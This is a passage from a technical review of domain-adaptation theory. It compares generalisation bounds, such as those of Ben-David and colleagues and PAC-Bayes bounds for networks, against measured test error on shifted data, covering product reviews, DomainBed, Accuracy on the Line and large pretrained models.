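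√d · √( α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S ) + (1 − α)·A.

If training data are unlimited, this becomes α·√(d/m_T) + (1 − α)·A, a straight line in α, so the minimum lies at one end. The learner should rely on training data alone if A is below √(d/m_T), and on test data alone if A is above it. The switch happens at

m_T = d/A².

The best α is 1 for any amount of training data once the number of test examples exceeds this threshold. For the product reviews, with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled test reviews.

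Below the threshold, the best weight depends on both sample sizes. With 1,000 test reviews and 10,000 training reviews, α should be 0.27, so each test review counts about four times as much as a training review. With 100,000 training reviews, α falls to 0.08, but each test review counts about eight times as much. Below 3,130 test reviews, the best α in Ben-David and colleagues' formula is always less than 1, so the training reviews always get some weight, however few there are. This contradicts their description of a second threshold, below which the learner should ignore a small set of training examples.

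In the experiments, the measured error varied with α in much the same way as the formula's value. More labelled test reviews lowered the error and raised the best α, and the α that minimised the formula always gave a low test error.

The threshold itself is less reliable. Restoring the constants of Theorem 3 raises it from 3,130 to more than 300,000. It also marks where training data stop improving the bound, which may be far from where they stop reducing the error. In the example with training inputs between 0 and 2 and test inputs between 0 and 1, d is 1, A is 0.5 and the simplified threshold is four test examples. A learner that discarded its training data at that threshold and put its cut-off at the largest test input below 0.5 would have an expected error of about 19%. If it used a thousand training examples instead, its expected error would be 0.2%.

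### Choosing among candidate invariant predictors

Labelled test data can also answer the previous section's question of which features keep their relation to the label. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear regression with squared loss. The learner has a list of feature sets that may be invariant. The list can come from partial knowledge of causes and effects, or from checking which relations stay the same across several training environments. The learner fits a predictor for each set on the plentiful training data, then uses n labelled test examples to choose among the predictors.

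In their example, the severity Y of an illness has two causes, X1 and X2, and two symptoms, X3 and X4:

Y = X1 + X2 + U,  X3 = Y + V + t,  X4 = Y + W,

where U, V and W are independent noise terms with variance 1. The shift t is 0 in training and unknown at the new hospital. The causes may shift as well, without affecting the following test errors.

| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1.5 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
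| X1, X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X2, X4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.33 |

The first two candidates are invariant, but using all four features is better when t is below about 1.2. We cannot determine t, and therefore the best candidate, from training data.

The number of test examples needed for the choice depends on the **risk margin** Δ, the difference between a candidate's test risk and the best candidate's. For the last two rows, Δ is 0.08 at t = 1.5 and 0.83 at t = 3. A larger shift makes the choice easier because the unstable predictor does visibly worse.

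Comparing average losses in the usual way guarantees a correct choice only after about 1/Δ² examples. For squared loss, about 1/Δ can be enough if the best candidate is nearly optimal. A competitor that trails it by a small margin Δ then makes nearly the same predictions, so the difference between their losses varies little from patient to patient, with a variance roughly proportional to Δ. Over n examples, the average difference is uncertain by about √(Δ/n), which falls below Δ once n exceeds 1/Δ. A margin of 0.01 therefore requires on the order of 100 examples rather than 10,000.

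The algorithm of Kostin and colleagues achieves this rate in two stages, each of which uses half of the labelled test data:

1. It fits an ordinary regression on the test data alone and discards every candidate whose predictions differ from it by more than about d/n in mean square, where d is the number of features. If no candidate is left, it returns the test-only regression.
2. It combines the remaining M candidates into a weighted aggregate, whose risk exceeds that of the best candidate by at most about log(M)/n. It discards candidates that lie further than this from the aggregate, and repeats the step with the rest until nothing changes. If a round would discard all of them, it returns the one closest to the aggregate.

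The first stage protects against negative transfer, which means doing worse than if one had ignored the training data.

Let ε* be the excess test risk of the best candidate. Up to constants, the excess risk of the result is at most the smaller of

d/n  and  ε* + (largest undetected margin) + √(d/n_S),

where n_S is the number of training examples. An undetected margin is one too small for the algorithm to rule out. If ε* is small and training data are abundant, it is at most of order log(M)/n, and it is zero if all the margins are larger than that. If ε* is not small, the theorem only guarantees a multiple of ε*.

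Lower bounds show that the dependence on the margin is necessary. With two candidates and fewer than about 1/Δ labelled test examples, any method that must choose one of the candidates picks the worse one with at least constant probability, even with unlimited training data. A method that can return any predictor still has an excess risk of at least Δ/8 with constant probability. The upper and lower bounds therefore match for two candidates. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the log(M) factor is necessary for longer lists.

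Ordinary regression on test data needs about d/ε labelled examples to reach an excess risk of ε. With a good candidate on the list and wide margins, about d examples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, and this number does not grow as ε shrinks. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this means roughly a few hundred labelled patients instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The result also requires bounded data, no redundant features, and test inputs that vary little in directions where the training inputs hardly vary.

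None of this helps to reach an ε below ε*. In the example, the best possible error at the new hospital is 0.33 for every t, so the predictor based on X1, X2 and X4 always has an excess risk of 0.17. This constant does disappear from the bound once n exceeds about d/ε*, because d/n is then the smaller of the two terms. From then on, the training data no longer improve the guarantee.

Simulations of the example show the effect of the margin. For large shifts, four labelled test examples were enough for the algorithm to settle on X1, X2 and X4, even when it started with all 16 subsets of the features. For medium shifts, it often kept unstable candidates and did worse than the predictor that uses X1, X2 and X4, but increasing the number of test examples to eight reduced the problem. In an experiment with gene-expression data, no feature set passed the test for invariance across the training environments,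 so Kostin and colleagues gave the algorithm all 512 subsets of nine genes. A longer list adds little to the bound, since log(512) is only nine times log(2).

### Measuring the error directly

All the methods so far try to learn something about the test environment in order to choose or certify a model. If the model is already fixed, labelled test data allow a much simpler step, which is to count its errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on n random test examples differs from the true one by at most

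√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence this is 0.14 for 100 examples, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.014 for 10,000. The formula contains no divergence, no joint error and no VC dimension, and it tends to zero. It holds for a classifier with ten parameters and for one with ten billion.

The upper limit from the disagreement discrepancy on logits overstated the error by 0.15 on average, at 99% confidence. About 100 labelled test examples give a limit with the same average slack and confidence, without any assumption about critics. Unlabelled methods are therefore most useful where even a hundred labels are hard to get, for example when a diagnosis takes years to confirm.

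Direct measurement requires the model to be independent of the labels used to test it. If a hospital uses the same 1,000 patients to choose the best of 1,000 models, the guarantee has to cover every model, and the margin grows from 0.04 to 0.07. If it retrains the model on these patients, the guarantee again depends on the complexity of the whole model class. The patients also have to be a random sample of those the model will serve. Measuring the error rate does not lower it, so a hospital with few labels has to decide how many to use for improving the model and how many for checking it.

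The same step appears in recent work on language models. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models that practitioners train on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs with tests. Their main theorem assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the m training prompts. If C is the number of bits needed to describe what training changed in the model, the accuracy on new prompts is at least the accuracy on the training prompts minus roughly

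√( (C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

C takes the place of the VC dimension here. To keep C small, Zhu and colleagues compressed the changes to a four-billion-parameter model into 3,984 numbers with five possible values each. For mathematics, the compressed changes took 7,726 bits, which gives a penalty of about 0.08 with 456,285 training prompts.

This theorem does not cover a new prompt distribution. For that case, Zhu and colleagues add a second theorem, which assumes an evaluation set of m′ prompts from the new distribution and a program that can check the answers. The model must not depend on this set. Both terms with C then drop out. With n′ answers per prompt, the accuracy on the new distribution is at least the measured accuracy minus

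(1 + 1/√n′) · √( ln(2/δ) / (2m′) ).

For 1,000 prompts with 64 answers each, this is 0.048 at 95% confidence. The factor 1 + 1/√n′ is unnecessary because the prompts' average scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly. Its one-sided version gives 0.039.

Zhu and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and tested each on the other three subjects. All twelve lower limits on accuracy were above zero, and nine were higher than the original model's accuracy. The mathematics model did best, with a limit on general knowledge 25.9 percentage points above the original model's accuracy. The database model's limit on mathematics was 4 points below the original model's accuracy. The calculations used no divergence between prompts, and each limit applies only to the distribution its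 evaluation set came from.

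## Do the bounds match error measured on shifted data?

Counting a model's errors in a new environment is also a way to check the theory. A bound can be correct and still be of little use, so we need three separate tests:

- **Value:** is the bound lower than the error of guessing, which is 50% for two equally common labels?
- **Ranking:** do models or environments with a lower bound also have a lower measured error?
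- **Trend:** when the learner gets more data, or the environments move further apart, does the bound change in the way the measured error does?

Whether a bound ranks models correctly is separate from whether it is below the error rate of guessing. A bound equal to the true error plus 200 percentage points would rank models perfectly but always exceed that rate. Bounds of 45% and 40% for two models with errors of 10% and 20% are both below it, but they put the models in the wrong order.

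### Product reviews

Ben-David and colleagues ran an experiment on Amazon reviews, with 1,600 labelled and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. They counted reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. The linear classifier's inputs were the frequencies of the 1,600 most common words and word pairs. Clothing was the test environment.

The bound fails the value test by a wide margin. With 1,600 labelled reviews, the sampling term of Theorem 3 is at least 16 at 95% confidence, and bringing it below 0.5 takes more than three million reviews. Ben-David and colleagues knew they had far too little data for meaningful values, so they plotted the simplified formula from the previous section, in which the distance alone was too large for books and DVDs.

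The results for ranking and trend are better. Ranking the four product types by distance gave the same order as ranking them by test error, but this is weak evidence, since an unrelated measure would give that order one time in 24. The measured error also varied with the weight α much as the formula predicts. With enough labelled clothing reviews, using only those worked best, however many reviews of a distant product type were available, as expected if more data from the distant type does not remove the residual error.

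These results depend on the joint error λ being small for this task. If many words had been praise for one product and criticism for another, λ would have been larger. The distance depends only on the inputs, so it would not have reflected the increase.

### Bounds computed for neural networks

Hardly anyone had calculated such bounds for neural networks when Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 of them in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. None of the papers that proposed these bounds had computed its bound in full. Computing 22 of them requires a quantity that nobody can estimate without test labels, even if we assume covariate shift and training data that cover all test inputs.

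Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four bounds, two from the literature and two that they adapted. The VC dimension of a modern network is too large to give a useful bound, so they used PAC-Bayes analysis, which bounds the average error of networks whose weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The complexity penalty is the KL divergence of this distribution from a prior distribution, which must not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound.

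One of the adapted bounds weights each training example by how much more common its input is in the test environment. With m examples and a largest weight of β, it reads

average test error ≤ (1/γ) · (weighted training error) + β · (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

for any γ between 0 and 1 that one fixes in advance. The bound contains no divergence between environments and no λ. Under covariate shift, the weighted training error of a fixed network equals its test error on average, so the shift adds no constant. Instead, it multiplies the sampling term. With γ = ½ and 50,000 examples, keeping the second term below 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at most about 2,500 without shift, but only about 220 if β is 11.

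Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks that satisfy the bound's assumptions:

- **Digits.** The images come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from MNIST-M, which puts the same kind of digits on photographic backgrounds. In training, the share of MNIST-M images rises from 1/12 for zeros to 10/12 for nines. The remaining images form the test environment. The network has to decide whether a digit is below 5.
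- **Chest X-rays.** The training environment combines one collection, CheXpert, with a fifth of another, ChestX-ray14. The other 89,696 images of ChestX-ray14 form the test environment. The network has to decide whether an image has the label "No Finding".

β is about 11 in both tasks, and the calculations used the exact weights. Even so, all four bounds were above 1 when the prior used no training data.

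The bounds became much tighter with a prior based on data. Breitholtz and Johansson trained the network on part of the data for one epoch (a single pass) and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then continued training on all the data and evaluated the bound on the part that the prior had not used. The tightest of the four bounds includes a term that requires test labels, but the weighted bound was nearly as tight and doesn't require them.

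A bound for a neural network can therefore pass the value test under favourable conditions. But the KL divergence is small only while the network is close to the prior, and the calculation is then not very different from measuring a weighted error on held-out data. The weights also exist only if the training data cover the test inputs. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that a common benchmark that moves from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits clearly violates this condition. The fourth bound does not formally need such coverage, but the distance it uses between raw images was large and the same for every network, so training could not reduce it.

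The bounds worked less well for ranking models. The KL divergence grew during training, so the bound and the test error were lowest at different points, and the bounds therefore can't be used to decide when to stop training. Across three network designs, lower bounds tended to go with lower test errors, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider this inconclusive. They also varied the size of the X-ray images to see whether the bound tracked changes in test error. Larger images seemed to lower the test error but did not consistently lower the bound.

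For these networks, most of the looseness in the bounds came from the sampling terms, which more data would shrink, rather than from the residual. In the examples with cut-offs, the constant was the main problem.

### Can the theory rank trained models?

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) ran a much larger ranking test in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on three image collections: digits at different rotations, and two sets of photographs and drawings called VLCS and PACS. For each choice of training environments, they tried 100 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They used half of the test-environment data to calculate the terms of the bounds and the other half to measure the error.

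The bounds were loose because the network's features made it easy to tell the environments apart, which made the divergence large. The joint error was small, so a single classifier on those features could work in both environments. The same happens in the earlier example with two scanners, where the divergence is maximal but the model is always right.

Vedantam and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. They calculated it within each set of environments and averaged the results. On its own, a network's error in its training environments had a correlation of 0.71 with its test error. The table shows the correlations when they added the other terms.

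| Distance in the bound | Training error + distance + λ | Training error + distance |
|---|---|---|
| HΔH-divergence, one-environment bound | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| HΔH-divergence, several-environment bound | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Divergence based on single classifiers | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Adding the distance to the training-environment error ranks the networks much less accurately than using that error alone. The distance varies between networks for reasons that have little to do with test error, and in an unweighted sum this variation obscures the differences in training-environment error. Adding λ helps, but λ depends on the test labels, so it is not available for prediction.

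The distance does contain some information. Vedantam and colleagues also fitted a formula that gives the training-environment error and the distance separate weights. The correlation rose to 0.77 when they fitted the weights to each set of environments, but was only 0.34 when they used the same weights for every set. The right scale for the distance therefore differs between sets, and finding it requires test labels.

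This is consistent with the result for product reviews. Ben-David and colleagues compared training environments using the same kind of classifier, while Vedantam and colleagues compared networks that shared the same environments. For a fixed hypothesis class, the divergence and λ in Theorem 2 are the same for every model, so the theorem can rank those models only by their training-environment error. The extra terms differ between the networks in Vedantam and colleagues' comparison because each network has its own features.

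The entropy of a network's predictions on test inputs, a measure of how uncertain the network is, did slightly better than the training-environment error, with a correlation of 0.73. It requires no labels. Its advantage came from the rotated digits, and it did worse on the other two collections. No theorem supports it, and it can fail badly. In the coloured digits from the section on invariant features, both colours appear about equally often in every environment. The predictions of a classifier that uses only colour are therefore as certain in the test environment as in training, although its error rises from 15% to 90%.

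### Does error fall as environments are added?

Two 2026 papers by the same group test whether error changes in the direction their bounds predict. In *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) divide a model's features into three kinds: those with the same distribution everywhere, those with the same distribution only across the training environments, and those that vary across them. In their bound, aligning the training environments reduces the term for features that vary across those environments, and more diverse training environments can reduce the term for features that only appear stable.

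The experiments used MixStyle to increase diversity. It creates artificial environments by mixing the visual styles of images from existing ones. Each data set has four environments, and each served once as the test environment. The table shows the average test accuracy over the four cases.

| Training environments | Digits | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 real | 62.3% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
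| 3 real + 1 mixed | 71.9% | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| 3 real + 3 mixed | 78.1% | 79.3% | 62.8% |

Test error fell, as predicted, when the number of environments E rose from three to six, but the size of the drop varied widely. It was 42% on the digits, 17% on PACS and 2% on Office-Home, whereas a term proportional to 1/√E would fall by 29%. The mixed environments are not independent draws from a meta-distribution, so the 1/√E rate need not apply to them. The earlier coloured-digit experiment of Wang, Wu and Zhang is a cleaner test because it can create any number of environments from one population.

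A second experiment combined MixStyle with alignment and measured the gap between test error and training error. In seven of the twelve test environments, each method reduced the gap and the combination reduced it most. The clearest exception was the photographs in PACS, where alignment increased both the gap and the training error. Wang, Bai and colleagues suspect that alignment removed information about the classes, a danger identified in the theory of alignment.

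They also tracked how easily a classifier could use a network's features to tell the training environments apart. With plain ERM, the divergence measured this way stayed at its maximum throughout training. In the bound of Sicilia and colleagues, a maximal HΔH-divergence between training environments contributes 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Yet plain ERM correctly classified 75% of the PACS test images, which fall into seven classes. Alignment lowered the divergence, but the IRM penalty, which is not designed to make feature distributions alike, did not.

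In the other paper, on curvature, Wang and colleagues derived a bound that improves as the curvature of the feature space increases. To test it, they forced a network's features onto spheres of a chosen radius R, which have curvature 1/R². In most cases, the gap between test error and training error was smaller on smaller spheres. The exception was again the photographs in PACS, where the gap was small for every radius.

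The gap between training and test error is a poor measure because a small sphere also makes the training data harder to fit. Suppose a network on a large sphere has a training error of 0% and a test error of 30%, while one on a small sphere has 10% and 38%. The gap falls from 30 to 28 points even though the test error rises. Wang and colleagues report that training accuracy did vary with the radius, and they describe the result as supporting evidence rather than a decisive test.

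The same paper compared training on one, two and three real environments, and on three real environments plus three mixed ones. The gap usually shrank as the number of environments grew, but the results for photographs in PACS fluctuated and those for clip art in Office-Home changed little. Going from one real environment to three also gives the network more images, so part of the improvement may come from a reduction in ordinary sampling error.

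### The benchmark result for ERM

Many authors use bounds to motivate new training methods, so we can also compare these methods' test error with ERM's. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built the DomainBed benchmark to do this. They first compared their own version of ERM with the best published results on four data sets.

| Data set | Best earlier method | ERM |
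|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

This comparison favours ERM, because on the last three data sets Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work, along with random crops and colour changes during training. Their main experiment therefore used the same networks and image changes for nine algorithms, including IRM, DANN and other alignment methods. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test environment, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When carefully implemented, ERM matched the state of the art on all seven data sets.

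Part of the explanation is how researchers choose settings such as the weight of the IRM penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method of choosing them assumes something about the test environment. Holding out some examples from each training environment assumes that the test environment is similar to the training environments. Holding out one whole environment at a time assumes that the training and test environments are drawn from the same distribution over environments. Using data from the test environment breaks the rules of domain generalisation. Some earlier papers did not explain how they chose their settings, so readers could not rule out that they had used test data.

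Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. *ERM++* (2023) tunes parts of ERM that earlier comparisons had neglected, including the length of training, the starting weights and the use of validation data. Zhu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on posterior drift, cite its result that the tuned version beat all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. They list similar observations on other benchmarks and argue that the way to improve on ERM is to use information about the environment when making predictions.

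The finding agrees with the theorem of Gouk and colleagues that no general-purpose method can substantially outperform ERM in the worst case. But it may also reflect the choice of data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that only one of the seven, the coloured digits, changes the relation between image and label. Methods designed to find a stable relation have little to gain on the other six, where only the images change.

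### When test accuracy follows training accuracy

Vedantam and colleagues found that training-environment error predicted test error better than the theory's distances did. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, had reported a stronger form of this pattern. They plotted the accuracy of many models in a shifted environment against their accuracy in the training environment. With both axes rescaled, the points lay close to a straight line for satellite images, wildlife photographs and variants of two standard image collections. The pattern held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training, and it was more precise than one would expect from adaptation theory. It was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for tissue images from different hospitals.

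Suppose the test error were a continuous, increasing function of the training-environment error for every model in the hypothesis class. Then the best model in the training environment would also be the best in the test environment, and the excess test risk of ERM would go to zero with more data. Any constant term in a bound on that excess risk would therefore be slack.

The measurements cannot establish this because they cover only models that someone has trained. The linear example from the first section illustrates this limitation. The table lists three predictors, their training error at a hospital with slope 1, and their test error at two other hospitals.

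| Predictor | Training error, slope 1 | Test error, slope 1.5 | Test error, slope −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3X1 + X2)/4 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 3.5 |

At slope 1.5, a lower training error goes with a lower test error among these three predictors. The pattern does not extend to the best predictor for that slope, which has a lower test error (0.31) than the pooled predictor despite a higher training error (0.56). The pooled predictor therefore has an excess risk of 0.07, which more data from the first hospital would not remove.

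The drop in accuracy between two environments also does not measure the residual. Suppose two models with 90% and 95% accuracy in the training environment reach 80% and 88% in the test environment. The test images may simply be blurrier, so that no model in the class could do better and there is no excess risk. Or the models may rely on a background that has changed, and another model in the class would avoid the errors. Both cases can produce the same line when test accuracy is plotted against training accuracy.

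At slope −1, the predictor with the lowest training error has the highest test error. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) shows that this reversal can also happen without a change in how an informative feature relates to the label. Some wrong training labels and many irrelevant input features are enough. A flexible model can use the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, which does little harm while those features are distributed as in training but causes errors when their distribution shifts. Sanyal and colleagues found that larger data sets did not fix the problem and could make it worse.

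In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) use the line to criticise the benchmarks themselves. A benchmark can show the harm of relying on an unstable feature only if the shift makes that feature misleading enough. They derive conditions for such a shift, under which training and test accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, but most popular benchmarks do have one. These benchmarks resemble the hospital with slope 1.5 in the table, where dropping X2 looks like a mistake even though keeping it is a mistake at the hospital with slope −1.

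Despite this criticism, ERM may still be a good choice in practice. If most hospitals differ only as much as those with slopes 1 and 1.5, benchmarks with a rising line represent them well. But these benchmarks cannot show how a model would perform at the hospital with slope −1, which a bound over all possible slopes has to include.

### Large pretrained models

Comparisons between ERM and specialised methods increasingly start from a model already trained on a huge dataset. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of an image, calls this a paradigm shift. Classic methods tried to extract general features from the labelled training environment. Newer ones assume that a model trained on web images already has such features, and they use the labelled data mainly to adapt the model to the task without losing them.

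Pretraining on web-scale data makes the divergence and λ harder to interpret, because both compare the test environment with a known training environment, and web-scale collections rarely come with a usable description of their environments. One way around this is to treat the pretrained features as fixed and apply the theory only to the classifier trained on top, with the labelled adaptation data as the training environment. A linear classifier on 1,000 features has a VC dimension of 1,001, however large the pretrained model is.

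The sampling terms are valid only if the features do not depend on those labelled data, so the guarantee fails if the web collection contained them. If the collection contained images from the test environment, high test accuracy may reflect the model's earlier exposure to that environment rather than an ability to cope with new ones.

Breitholtz and Johansson had to set aside part of their training data to obtain a good prior for their PAC-Bayes bounds. A pretrained model can also provide a good prior, without using any of this data, provided that it was not trained on the examples used to evaluate the bound. The compression bound of Zhu, Alur and Kang for language models is similar, because its penalty depends only on what the additional training changed.
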